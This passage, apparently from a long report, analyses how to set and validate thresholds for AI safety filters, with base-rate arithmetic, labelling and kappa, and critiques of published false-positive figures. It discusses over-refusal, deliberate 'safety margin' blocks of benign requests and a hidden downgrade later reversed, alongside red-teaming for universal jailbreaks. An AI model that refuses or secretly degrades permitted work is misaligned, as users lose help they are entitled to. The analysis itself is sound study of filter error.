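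One of the drivers in the case, Balvinder Singh Kang, gave a roadside reading of 157. About an hour and a half later he gave two specimens at the station, and the lower one read 143, still far over the limit. His solicitor argued that the court should have ignored the roadside reading. The judges disagreed, because the magistrates' court had convicted him on the station reading and used the roadside one only to support the machine's reliability. Prosecutors don't have to produce the roadside figure, according to a note on another case in the New Law Journal's *Road Traffic* (2007).

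Kang was under arrest between the two tests. Arresting someone on a preliminary result is serious, but the law allows it because the arrest is short and leads promptly to a better test. An account suspension could work the same way if a proper check followed within hours. A suspension that lasts until the user gets someone's attention is closer to a conviction based on the roadside reading.

### Adding a second test to a filter

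Suppose a second classifier reviews the 67 flagged items and confirms 95% of the real violations and 2% of the false alarms. It would confirm about 17 violations and one permitted item, so 95% of the confirmed flags would be correct, above the 90% needed for a ban. But if the second classifier was trained on similar examples and repeats half of the first one's mistakes, it would confirm about 25 permitted items instead of one, and only 41% of the confirmed flags would be correct.

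Anthropic passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which counts as a confirmatory test only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first screen. A company can measure this by giving both classifiers the same permitted items and counting how many both flag. Running the same classifier twice adds almost no evidence, just as a repeat immunoassay would react again to the antibiotic that caused the first false positive.

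Neither classifier can establish whether a user has a legitimate reason for asking. A filter may correctly identify a question about a toxin, but the person asking may be a toxicologist with a good reason to ask. Someone therefore has to look at the context, and preferably ask the user, before a ban rather than only after the user complains.

Having people review every ban would be expensive, though perhaps less so than companies might suggest. Anthropic's 1.45 million bans in half a year come to nearly 8,000 a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 165 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the week. Many cases, such as bulk registrations by spammers, would need much less than ten minutes. No company could review every refusal as closely, but at a threshold of 1% it doesn't need to.

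### Diversion to a weaker model

A company can also reduce the harm a filter does when it is wrong. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answer requests that its classifiers flagged as concerning cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities. The company promised to tell users whenever this happened and called it a far better experience than a refusal. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic's Dianne Penn said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model.

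Diversion changes the arithmetic for refusals as well. Keep the earlier costs, and suppose that a needless diversion is a fifth as bad as a needless refusal and that the weaker model prevents 90% of the harm:

| Response | Cost if the request is permitted | Cost if it is prohibited |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full answer | 0 | 99 |
| Diversion | 0.2 | 9.9 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0 |

To minimize expected loss, the company should answer in full when the probability of a violation is below about 0.2%, divert between 0.2% and 7.5%, and refuse above that. Without diversion, it should refuse above 1%. Adding a milder option therefore raises the proof needed for refusal, because refusal must now be better than diversion as well as better than answering in full. The benefit of diversion depends on the weaker model being unable to do the dangerous part. Axios reported that Opus 4.8 could not complete the high-risk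 requests.

Users also need to know about a downgrade for its harm to stay small. At launch, Anthropic had a separate safeguard for requests about developing frontier AI models. Willison notes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the model's technical documentation described limiting its effectiveness on such work without notifying the user. AI researchers objected loudly. Within days, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 and that developers using its API would get a reason (Fortune, 2026). "We made the wrong tradeoff", the company admitted. A hidden downgrade is probably harder to evade, but its harm to users isn't small enough to justify acting on weak evidence.

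Even a visible switch affects more than one answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, and the original request may then trigger another switch. Users can turn automatic switching off. A flag then pauses the conversation, and the user chooses whether to rephrase the message or send it to a weaker model.

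Anthropic's billing partly follows the cost-based principle. When a classifier stops a request before the model has written anything, the company charges for it only if it falls under biology, frontier AI development or attempts to copy the model. Anthropic says its false positive rates are lowest in those categories.

### Warnings, suspensions and bans

The penalties companies publish generally get heavier with repeated violations. OpenAI can warn or temporarily suspend people who seek child sexual abuse material, and permanently remove them after repeated violations, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*. Anthropic has prohibited sustained cruelty to Claude since November 12, 2026. Kimmins (2026), in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*, reports that the rule covers only extreme, repeated behaviour with no discernible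 purpose. Ending the conversation remains the main response, although users risk losing their accounts. Kimmins adds that it isn't clear how Anthropic will distinguish cruelty from frustration.

Escalation makes sense if each new flag adds evidence. With the invented filter, a single flag raises the probability of a violation from 2% to 27%. If later flags were independent tests of the same question about the same user, a second would raise it to 87% and a third to 99%. But the flags come from the same filter, whose errors probably cluster on the same people, so a company that counts violations toward a ban should confirm at least some of them by other means.

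A warning can help produce that evidence. Someone who meant no harm has a chance to stop or explain, so carrying on afterwards is more incriminating than the first flag. This works only if the user can tell what the warning was about. A crime novelist who gets a vague notice and keeps writing the same novel hasn't shown bad intent.

### When one miss could be catastrophic

One objection to requiring proof before acting is that some misses would do too much harm. A company that waits until it is 90% sure someone is building a biological weapon has waited too long. Anthropic made this argument for Fable 5, which it judged could give a malicious user capabilities available nowhere else. It also pointed out that skilled attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. It said the alternative to its broad biology blocks was to delay the model's release by weeks or months.

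The objection is right for refusals and diversions, and the formula gives the same result. If a miss is a million times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold falls to about one in a million, and blocking almost all biology requests may be reasonable until the filter improves.

The case for a ban should count only the harm that refusals wouldn't already prevent. Suppose that a miss causes a million units of harm and a wrongful ban causes 1,000. If nothing else prevented the harm, a ban would be justified at a 0.1% probability that the user would cause it. If refusals already prevent 99.9% of the harm, a ban can prevent at most the remaining 1,000 units, and its threshold rises to 50%. The threshold should be higher still if banned users can easily open new accounts.

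This reply is weaker when refusals don't prevent all of the harm. If they prevent only 99% of it, the threshold for a ban drops back to about 9%. Outside testers searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal way around Fable 5's classifiers, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic doubts that anyone can rule out such methods completely. A company facing a determined attacker may therefore need to do more than refuse the attacker's requests.

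Weak evidence of a terrible risk can justify quick action if the company can undo it. A temporary suspension takes effect as fast as a permanent ban and prevents as much harm during the review, so any lasting penalty can wait until the review is finished. The transport rules similarly let an employer with a stand-down waiver take a worker off safety-critical duty after a laboratory-confirmed positive test, before the review officer has finished, without having to dismiss the worker.

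Reversible actions can have a lasting effect when they are repeated. Anthropic advises against using Fable models for professional biology research because so many legitimate requests will go to a weaker model. For a virologist, that amounts to exclusion, even if each diversion is mild. The company's verification programme for life scientists is a partial remedy because it vets users in advance and gives those it approves looser safeguards on some models.

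### Who should set the costs

Ling and Sheng say that experts in the field can estimate how much harm each kind of error does. That is reasonable for the damage a pathogen or a piece of malware could do, but an expert on pathogens has no special knowledge of how much losing an account harms a user. A company knows best how errors affect its own business, but those effects differ from the effects on everyone else. With a wrongful ban, the company may lose one subscription while the user loses years of work, and a miss may bring the company a lawsuit and terrible publicity.

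The harm from a wrong decision also varies from case to case. In Elkan's card example, a bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the amount of the payment, so it needs less evidence of fraud to stop a large payment than a small one. By the same reasoning, a company should require more proof before closing an account that somebody's business depends on than before closing one opened that morning.

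Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A company could easily make that mistake with bans by counting the harm that a correct ban prevents as a benefit, then counting the same harm again as the cost of a miss. In the nine-to-one case, this would lower the threshold from 90% to 82%.

In federal drug testing, the Secretary of Health and Human Services publishes the cutoffs every year for both the initial and confirmatory tests. Laboratories and employing agencies can't choose their own, and an agency needs permission to test routinely for another drug. No outside authority sets equivalent standards for safety filters. Public pressure from AI researchers led to the change in Fable 5's hidden safeguard, but researchers can get an AI company's attention more easily than most people who lose an account over a misread photograph.

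A government list of thresholds for every kind of prohibited content would be slow to change, and some governments would use it to punish lawful speech. It seems better to let companies set the thresholds for refusals and diversions with outside advice, since they can correct mistakes quickly. Anthropic consulted internal and external experts when it narrowed its biology rules, two months after launch. The case for a minimum standard of proof set from outside the company is much stronger for bans, because the company decides how much proof is enough while the user bears most of the harm from a mistake.

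Companies could at least publish the ratio they use, which would tell an attacker very little. If a company won't, anyone who knows how often its flags are correct can work out what its actions imply about the ratio. A company that banned on all 67 of the invented filter's flags, of which 18 were right and 49 wrong, would be treating a wrongful ban as at most 18/49, or about a third, as bad as leaving a violator's account open, and few companies would want to defend that figure in public.

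## Defining what a correct decision is

The thresholds above depend on the probability that an item breaks a rule. In the invented example, 18 of the filter's flags were correct by assumption. In a real test, somebody has to decide which flags are correct, and competent people often disagree. A company therefore has to define what it is testing and how it will determine the right answer before it counts errors.

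### Writing the claim

Makers of medical devices begin by defining the intended use, which covers what the device is for, who will use it and on whom. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, defines validation in draft guidance from January 2025 as objective evidence that a product can consistently meet the requirements "for a specific intended use". The agency asks device makers not to use the word for tuning a model, as AI developers often do. A maker should also describe the setting, the degree of automation and how people will use the output.

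For a safety filter, the statement might look like this:

> The filter flags messages that seek instructions for a fatal drug overdose, as defined in rule 4.2 of the policy of 1 September. It covers English and Spanish text that adults type into the consumer chat app. A flag replaces the answer with information about where to get help. The company does not use the filter in its hospital app, or to suspend accounts.

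The statement excludes hospitals because nurses ask about overdoses as part of their job. It rules out suspensions because they need stronger proof. If the company later adds Portuguese or starts suspending people, it is making a new claim and needs new evidence.

The statement should also specify whether the rule applies to the request or the reply. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave seven openly available models 6,000 prompts from public datasets. The datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 8.5% drew a harmful reply from any of the models. Part of the gap arises because some of the datasets used "malicious" to mean an attempt to override the model's instructions. Even so, a filter could spot bad requests very well and still block mostly harmless exchanges.

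Medical researchers have a checklist for describing this kind of test. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, list 30 items that any report on a diagnostic test's accuracy should include. They stress that a test's error rates are not fixed properties, because they vary with the patients and the setting. Several items carry over to filters almost unchanged:

- the test's intended use and its role, such as sorting cases for a second test
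- the threshold, and whether the researchers fixed it in advance
- the reference standard, in enough detail for others to repeat it
- whether the people who applied the reference standard knew the test's result
- how the researchers handled indeterminate results
- how severe the disease was in those who had it, and what the other patients had instead

Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, add or modify 18 items for AI. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* covers who labelled the data, how experienced they were, and whether the data resemble what the system will encounter in use. These lists set no pass mark, and researchers don't always follow them. After the first STARD list appeared in 2003, studies reported on average only 1.4 more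 items than before.

### Building the reference standard

FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. The standard must not use the new test's result. Where no such method exists, an expert panel may be able to construct a standard, ideally before anyone collects a specimen. Most AI safety filters need a constructed standard because categories such as harassment have no established test.

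Defining a correct decision starts with a written policy, and a short one is rarely enough. Berlin and Swanda (2026) report in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* that their team at Cisco found three versions of its harassment rule: a public description, a workbook for human reviewers and the instructions inside the software. They contradicted one another on points such as whether criticising a public figure's work counts as harassment. The merged document is more than 300 lines long.

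Labellers need to practise on shared examples before the real work. They should not know what the filter decided, because a flag is a strong hint. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags, but figures like this have a weakness, since someone who reviews only flagged images already knows the filter's answer. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) were more careful in *Paved with True Intents*. Their six labellers practised on 30 shared prompts, then saw only the text of each prompt, without its original label or anyone else's answer.

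When labellers disagree, a senior reviewer can settle the answer. The reviewer must also examine the items on which the filter and the labellers disagree, and a sample of those on which they agree. Suppose a company sends the reviewer only the disagreements, which are 60 items in 1,000, and the reviewer finds the filter correct on 30. The company then reports an error rate of 3% instead of 6%, but nobody has checked the other 940 items, where the filter and the labellers may have made the same mistake. Reviewing only the disagreements can lower the measured error rate but never raise it, and the FDA knows of no valid way to estimate accuracy from the disagreements alone.

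In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 32,460 items from nine datasets. Three AI models labelled every item, and people settled the 12,327 on which the models differed. The other 20,133 items kept the labels the models agreed on, so any mistake that all three shared is now in the reference labels. A filter built on a similar model would be marked correct for repeating that mistake.

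If a company can't create a credible standard, it can still report how often the filter matches its moderators. It should call that figure "agreement", because the filter and the moderators can agree on a wrong decision.

### Cohen's kappa

Agreement between labellers is easy to overrate when most items are harmless, because two people who marked nearly everything "safe" without reading it would agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share that chance would produce, then

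$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Mishra and colleagues had two people judge the same 1,050 exchanges. One marked 161 harmful and the other 103, and they agreed on 92.57%. Those totals imply this table:

| | Second: harmful | Second: safe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First: harmful | 93 | 68 | 161 |
| First: safe | 10 | 879 | 889 |
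| Total | 103 | 947 | 1,050 |

The first person marked 15.3% of the exchanges harmful and the second 9.8%. If they had labelled at random at those rates, both would have chosen "harmful" on 1.5% of items and "safe" on 76.4%, so $p_e$ is 0.779. Kappa is then (0.926 − 0.779) ÷ (1 − 0.779), or about 0.66.

Sources differ on whether a kappa of 0.66 is good enough. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as a common minimum but notes that many texts recommend 0.80. Kappa tends to fall when one answer is rare. An adjusted version that sets chance agreement at one half gives 0.85 for the same two people. The FDA discourages relying on any single measure of overall agreement.

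The table is more informative. Of the 171 exchanges that at least one person thought harmful, they agreed on only 93, or 54%. If we treat the second person as the filter and the first as the reference standard, the filter has a miss rate of 42% and a false positive rate of 1.1%. If we swap their roles and keep every judgement the same, the miss rate is 10% and the false positive rate is 7.2%.

### How much labellers disagree

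Agreement was higher in *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic models, which reports 94.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.82 on whether 500 prompts were harmful. Kappa was 0.55 on prompts that Ferrao and colleagues chose because classifier predictions on them were uncertain. Their labellers also reversed 27.5% of the dataset's original labels, in both directions. Training on the new labels improved a classifier only slightly, which is weak evidence that they are better.

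Even experts disagree with one another. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who judged the model's replies agreed 71–77% of the time.

Labellers disagree much more often when a rule is broad. When three people applied Berlin and Swanda's detailed policies, they disagreed on 23 conversations per 1,000 for hate speech and 301 per 1,000 for non-violent crime, a category that ranges from copyright to drug manufacturing. Three AI models applying the same policies disagreed on only 14 and 84. Berlin and Swanda conclude that models should produce the labels, because people can't keep hundreds of lines of rules in mind and fall back on intuition. They found, for example, that people flagged death threats with no identifiable target, contrary to the policy.

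That is a reasonable way to find gaps in a policy, but consistent labels can still be wrong, and models may agree because they learned from similar text. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of AI labellers disagreed on 10–20% of items in BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. If the filter is itself a language model, people should make the final decision on at least a random sample of the labels.

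### How wrong labels limit what a test can show

In the earlier example of 1,000 items, 20 of which are prohibited, a perfect filter would flag exactly those 20. If the labellers mistakenly marked two of them as permitted, the filter would appear to be right on only 18 of its 20 flags, or 90%. A filter could score higher against those labels only by repeating the labellers' mistakes. If a ban required 95% of flags to be correct, this test could not justify bans based on even a perfect filter.

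Labelling a permitted item as prohibited distorts the measured miss rate more than the reverse mistake. If the labellers wrongly mark 10 of the 980 permitted items as prohibited, about 1%, a perfect filter appears to miss 10 of the 30 items labelled prohibited, or a third.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured the effect in image recognition, using a test set of pictures that earlier models had got wrong. About half of the best model's remaining errors were on pictures with no correct label, and accepting additional answers raised its score from 62.5% to 70.5%. But when the researchers also stopped counting answers that matched wrong original labels as correct, the gain on the images they examined was only about one point. Bad labels are probably less common in ordinary test sets, which aren't limited to pictures that models got wrong.

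Using several labellers per item reduces random mistakes, but it doesn't correct a misreading they all share, and a filter trained on the same misreading will appear more accurate than it is. A company should publish how often its labellers agree beside the filter's error rate, and be wary of any claimed error rate well below the labellers' rate of disagreement.

### Why benchmark figures don't compare

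Public benchmarks supply ready-made correct answers, and *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 of them for AI safety, but their categories rarely match. *Lost in Localization* (2025) had to map the categories of 11 filters onto its own. Threats that OpenAI files under harassment were moved to violence, while Google's harassment category was mapped to insults. A filter's "violence" scores on two benchmarks may therefore cover different content.

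The definitions can differ even more than the names. Berlin and Swanda had one model label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a popular safety benchmark, under several definitions of non-violent crime, including four published by companies and industry groups. Depending on which two definitions were compared, the labels differed on 20.9% to 58.7% of the conversations. HarmBench itself gives no working boundaries for its categories.

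A low score can mean that a filter is bad or that its developers used a different definition of a correct decision. On Mo and colleagues' combined benchmark, Meta's Llama Guard 3 separated safe from unsafe items 70% of the time but scored only 4 out of 100 at naming the category. After training on the benchmark's categories, it scored 69. But it scored only 29 on two datasets left out of that training, so unfamiliar categories can't fully explain the initial score of 4.

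A filter's error rate can also vary by subject matter. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from more than 150 real policies. On it, the same Llama Guard model missed 30% of prohibited items about cybersecurity and over 92% of those about writing code, so an average of the two rates would not describe its performance on either subject.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) converts seven benchmarks to one format in which a filter either flags an item or doesn't. This allows a fair ranking of filters on the same items. The ranking can't establish that a filter enforces a particular company's rule, because the combined answer key contains seven definitions of what should be flagged. To test that, the company has to label items under its own policy.

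### Spectrum bias

A test can also have the right rule and correct labels but too many easy items. Medical statisticians call this spectrum bias. The classic example is a study that compares very sick patients with very healthy people and leaves out those in between, who are difficult to diagnose. A filter test has the same problem if it contains only obvious cases, such as bomb-making instructions and cake recipes.

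Suppose the overdose filter wrongly flags 0.5% of everyday permitted messages but 30% of permitted messages about overdoses, such as a nurse asking what dose of a painkiller is dangerous. A test without such questions would give a false positive rate of 0.5%. In a hospital app where a fifth of permitted messages concern overdoses, the same filter would have a rate of 6.4%, nearly 13 times as high.

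A test made entirely of borderline items makes the filter look worse than it will be in ordinary use. It is better to include both borderline and clear-cut items, report the results separately, and weight each kind by its share in real use before calculating an overall rate. Berlin and Swanda, for example, oversample rare harmful conversations and then weight them back down. The groups of permitted items should reflect the people who have an innocent reason to come close to the rule, such as nurses, novelists, worried parents, and people recovering from addiction.

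### Judging intent, and when to answer "cannot tell"

Someone planning to poison a relative could send the nurse's question word for word. If 95 of every 100 people who send it have a legitimate reason, a filter that receives only the question must treat all 100 alike and will be wrong about at least five of them. Neither more training nor better labellers who see only the question can fix this.

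Labellers can judge only apparent intent. Ferrao and colleagues told theirs to infer the user's goal from the prompt alone and to assume nothing about motives that the text didn't support. This instruction is sensible but leaves a lot to each labeller's taste. One marked a request for an insult about someone's hairy back as "completely harmful". OpenAI points out that signs of danger may be spread across several messages, so labellers should see the whole conversation when the rule depends on it. A better reference standard would use facts the filter never had, much as doctors use a patient's later history to check a diagnosis. A company could ask a sample of flagged users what they were doing and verify some of the answers.

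It also helps to label intent and content separately, as Berlin and Swanda do. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a colleague shows bad intent even if the model refuses, while a user who asks for a summary of a public forum may receive abusive material without wanting any. A company may need only evidence of harmful content to block a reply, but it needs evidence of intent to ban the user for seeking harm.

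Labellers should be free to answer "cannot tell" when the decision depends on a fact that isn't in the material, such as the sender's profession or whether a threatened person exists. They shouldn't use it because the rule is vague or the item is tiring. A vague rule should be rewritten, and a tiring item should go to a second labeller. The "cannot tell" answers have to stay in the results. Ferrao and colleagues removed 11.4% of their annotations, mostly ones that labellers had marked as too ambiguous, nonsensical or otherwise unsuitable. That is reasonable for training data, but in a validation test it would remove some of the hardest cases.

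When labellers can't judge some decisions, the solution is to publish how many, as with inconclusive answers in forensic studies. FDA suggests calculating a test's performance twice when it gives equivocal results, once counting them as positive and once as negative. The same method works for uncertain labels. Suppose labellers review 200 flags and find 150 violations, 20 permitted items and 30 they can't judge. The share of correct flags is then between 75% and 90%. A company that requires 90% to justify a ban would reach it only by counting all 30 uncertain items as violations.

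The filter can also answer "cannot tell", provided the app then does something useful. Hu found that letting models abstain when they were unsure lowered every tested model's error rate on the remaining decisions, though by varying amounts. For the overdose question, the app could ask why the user wants to know, or give safety information that would help both a nurse and a frightened parent. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, a company may reasonably refuse a request it can't judge, but it shouldn't record that refusal as a violation by the user.

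## Measuring how often the filter is wrong

Once a company has a written rule and labellers who can apply it, it can start counting the filter's errors. The count should come from real requests and responses in the deployed system, because a filter that does well on invented examples may do badly on what people actually type.

### Sampling real traffic

The basic procedure is short:

1. Freeze the filter and its threshold, then draw items at random from production traffic.
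2. Have labellers decide whether each item breaks the rule, without seeing the filter's answer.
3. Compare the labels with the filter's flags, and count the wrong flags and the misses.
4. Publish the counts and an upper limit on each error rate, as PCAST did for fingerprints.

A company can test the filter in a shadow deployment. The filter scores live traffic and the company records the flags, but users get the same answers as before.

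An upper limit is most useful when the filter makes few errors or none. If it makes no errors on *n* permitted items, the exact binomial formula that PCAST used reduces to

$$(1-u)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A filter that wrongly flags none of 300 permitted messages could still have a false positive rate of 1%. To show a rate below 0.05%, a company needs about 6,000 permitted items without a single wrong flag, and more if it finds any:

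| Wrong flags found | Permitted items needed to show a rate below 0.05% |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 12,600 |
| 3 | 15,500 |

A good filter could easily fail a test on 6,000 items. If its true rate of wrong flags is 0.02%, it has a 70% chance of making at least one, which would fail the test. With 30,000 items, the company could allow up to eight wrong flags, and the same filter would pass about 85% of the time. The company should fix the sample size in advance, because adding items until the limit drops below the target gives a bad filter extra chances to pass.

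Many researchers use a simpler interval, the observed error rate plus or minus about two standard errors. If a filter makes no mistakes on ten test items, the calculated standard error is zero, so the interval makes the filter look perfect. The exact method avoids this problem and takes a computer no noticeable time.

Both methods assume that the items are independent. Suppose the 6,000 messages come from only 60 people, and the filter tends to be wrong about all of a person's messages or none of them. The sample then contains little more information than 60 independent messages would, and the upper limit is closer to 5% than to 0.05%. It is safer to draw users at random, take one message from each, and weight the results by how many messages each user sends.

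A company can measure the false positive rate with less labelling if it starts from the flagged exchanges, because they include every false positive. Suppose it runs the filter on a million exchanges and gets 500 flags, all of them wrong. If nearly all the exchanges are permitted, the false positive rate is 0.05%, with an upper limit of 0.054%. Labelling 6,000 random exchanges would find about three wrong flags and give an upper limit of 0.13%, with twelve times as much labelling. The labellers still shouldn't know which exchanges the filter flagged, so the company has to mix in some unflagged ones.

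### Setting a threshold that holds in use

A threshold that gives the right false positive rate in testing may give a different rate in use. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter with a 1% rate that sends 500 legitimate messages a day to human analysts. If the rate in use is 1.5%, the analysts get 750. A test on equal numbers of good and bad emails would barely show the difference.

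The remedy it examines is conformal prediction. The company scores *n* permitted items and compares each new item's score, *s*, with theirs:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of permitted items scoring at least } s}{n+1}$$

A filter that flags an item only when *p* is 0.05% or less will wrongly flag at most 0.05% of permitted items on average, however badly calibrated its scores are. With fewer than 1,999 permitted items, *p* can't get that low, so the filter flags nothing.

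The guarantee holds on average across all the samples the company might have drawn. With 1,999 items, there is a 37% chance that the threshold it sets has a true false positive rate above 0.05%. To be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than that, the company needs about 6,000 items, the same number the rule of three gives. The guarantee covers only false positives, and it requires new permitted items to come from the same mix as the tested ones, so it no longer holds if a hospital signs up or the product reaches a new country.

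### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic's published figures for its Constitutional Classifiers show how hard error rates can be to interpret. The company writes a list of permitted and prohibited subjects, has a language model generate examples of each, and trains classifiers on those examples. The classifiers mainly target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested one version of their classifiers on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers than without them, a difference of 19 conversations. Anthropic's post of the same name (2025) adds that the increase was not statistically significant. Chance could plausibly explain the increase, but the result is not evidence that the classifiers caused no extra refusals. If they caused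 all 19 and every one was a mistake, the exact upper confidence limit on the false positive rate would be about 0.56%.

The study is also well known for more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming, in which outsiders try to break a system on the company's behalf. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all the prohibited questions in a subject. But the red-teamers attacked an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The version with the 0.38-point rise used different rules, limited to chemical weapons, so the two results can't be combined as evidence about one filter. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the false positive rate on production traffic was about 1.74%, but the red-teamers had not attacked that version either.

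### The 0.05% refusal rate

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published the next version in January 2026, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They had run it as a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. A first stage, which reads the model's internal activity and takes little compute, passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The full system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

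Anthropic summarised this as a 0.05% refusal rate "on harmless queries" and an 87% drop from the original system. But Cunningham and colleagues define the figure as the proportion of all queries refused, which includes harmful queries correctly refused. The 2025 figure was measured on conversations. A conversation of eight queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, would have about a 0.4% chance of containing at least one refusal. The rules and the underlying models had also changed. In the researchers' comparison, their implementation of the older design refused 0.073% of production queries, so the new system refused about a third fewer. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but cost far more to run.

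A refusal rate is not a false positive rate, although the two are related. With *p* for prevalence, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false positive rate, as before, the refusal rate is

$$r=p(1-m)+(1-p)f$$

If prohibited queries are rare, *f* can't be much above *r*, so a refusal rate of 0.05% is good evidence that few permitted queries are refused. But it doesn't show what share of refusals are correct. Suppose the filter refuses 0.05% of all queries and catches 90% of prohibited ones. If 1 query in 100,000 is prohibited, fewer than 2% of the refusals are correct, but if 1 in 2,500 is prohibited, 72% are correct. Only labelling the refused queries can show which figure is closer to the truth.

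Anthropic's more recent statements are mostly comparisons, which can't be checked against a threshold. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable 5.2. Anthropic says on its support pages that it is working to reduce false positives below their current level.

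The meaning of "false positive" has also become less clear. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign, and calls this a safety margin. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch. The system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier is "not intended to block". Under that definition, a deliberate block might not count as a false positive, even if the user was doing nothing wrong. For example, Anthropic puts scanning publicly accessible systems in a low-risk category that it mostly expects to allow, but it still deliberately blocks a large fraction of such requests. A company that uses a safety margin should publish two false positive rates, one with the deliberate blocks and one without them.

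### Guardrail benchmarks

Someone choosing a filter will more often see benchmark scores than results from production traffic. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, published in 2026, compares specialist safety models from several companies, OpenAI's moderation service and two general-purpose models. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, did the work in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own models were among those tested, but says it conducted the analysis independently. Every model classified the same 7,232 prompts:

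| Dataset | Prompts | Contents |
|---|---:|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | AI-written and human-written prompts |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | real prompts to a public chatbot, about 7% toxic |
| XSTest | 450 | 250 safe prompts with alarming words, and 200 unsafe ones |

The main score is the average of the three F1 scores, with equal weight for each dataset, so one XSTest prompt counts about eleven times as much as one from ToxicChat. F1 combines the positive predictive value, *P*, with the share of prohibited items that the filter catches, *R*:

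$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Since *P* depends on prevalence, F1 does too. If the invented filter kept its 10% miss rate and 5% false positive rate on every dataset, its F1 would be 0.92 on XSTest's mix of prompts, 0.70 on ToxicChat's, and 0.41 on traffic where 2% of items are prohibited. Artificial Analysis also reports the shares of unsafe content caught and safe content allowed, which are more useful because anyone can combine them with the prevalence in their own traffic.

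Small benchmarks can't confirm low error rates. Even if a filter correctly allowed all 250 safe prompts in XSTest, we could conclude only that its false positive rate on similar prompts is probably below 1.2%. The comparison also left out the models' replies, so it can't measure how well a filter catches a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question.

Other published rates are much higher than Anthropic's. *Exstill* (2026) compares its own guard model with public ones on 72,229 items from 21 benchmarks in six languages. On one measure of false alarms, its model scored 9.8%, and three of the public models scored between 17.8% and 29.2%. *Bielik Guard* (2026) reports false positive rates of 16–17% for multilingual models on Polish prompts. These figures don't show that Anthropic's filter is hundreds of times better, because its rules cover a few kinds of weapon, most users never mention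 those subjects, and benchmarks tend to include many borderline items.

### Ten million exchanges

A false positive rate of 0.05% sounds low enough for almost any purpose. Suppose a filter with that rate screens 10 million exchanges, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful, and catches 90% of the harmful ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Permitted | 5,000 | 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |
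| Total | 5,090 | 9,994,910 | 10,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,090 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of about 1.8%. That is enough for a refusal under the earlier example, where the cost-based threshold was 1%, but nowhere near the 90% for a ban. Even the refusal passes narrowly. If only 1 exchange in 200,000 were harmful, the value would drop to 0.9%, and few companies know the prevalence of weapons requests to within a factor of two. (For a weapon that could kill thousands, the refusal threshold should be far below 1% anyway.)

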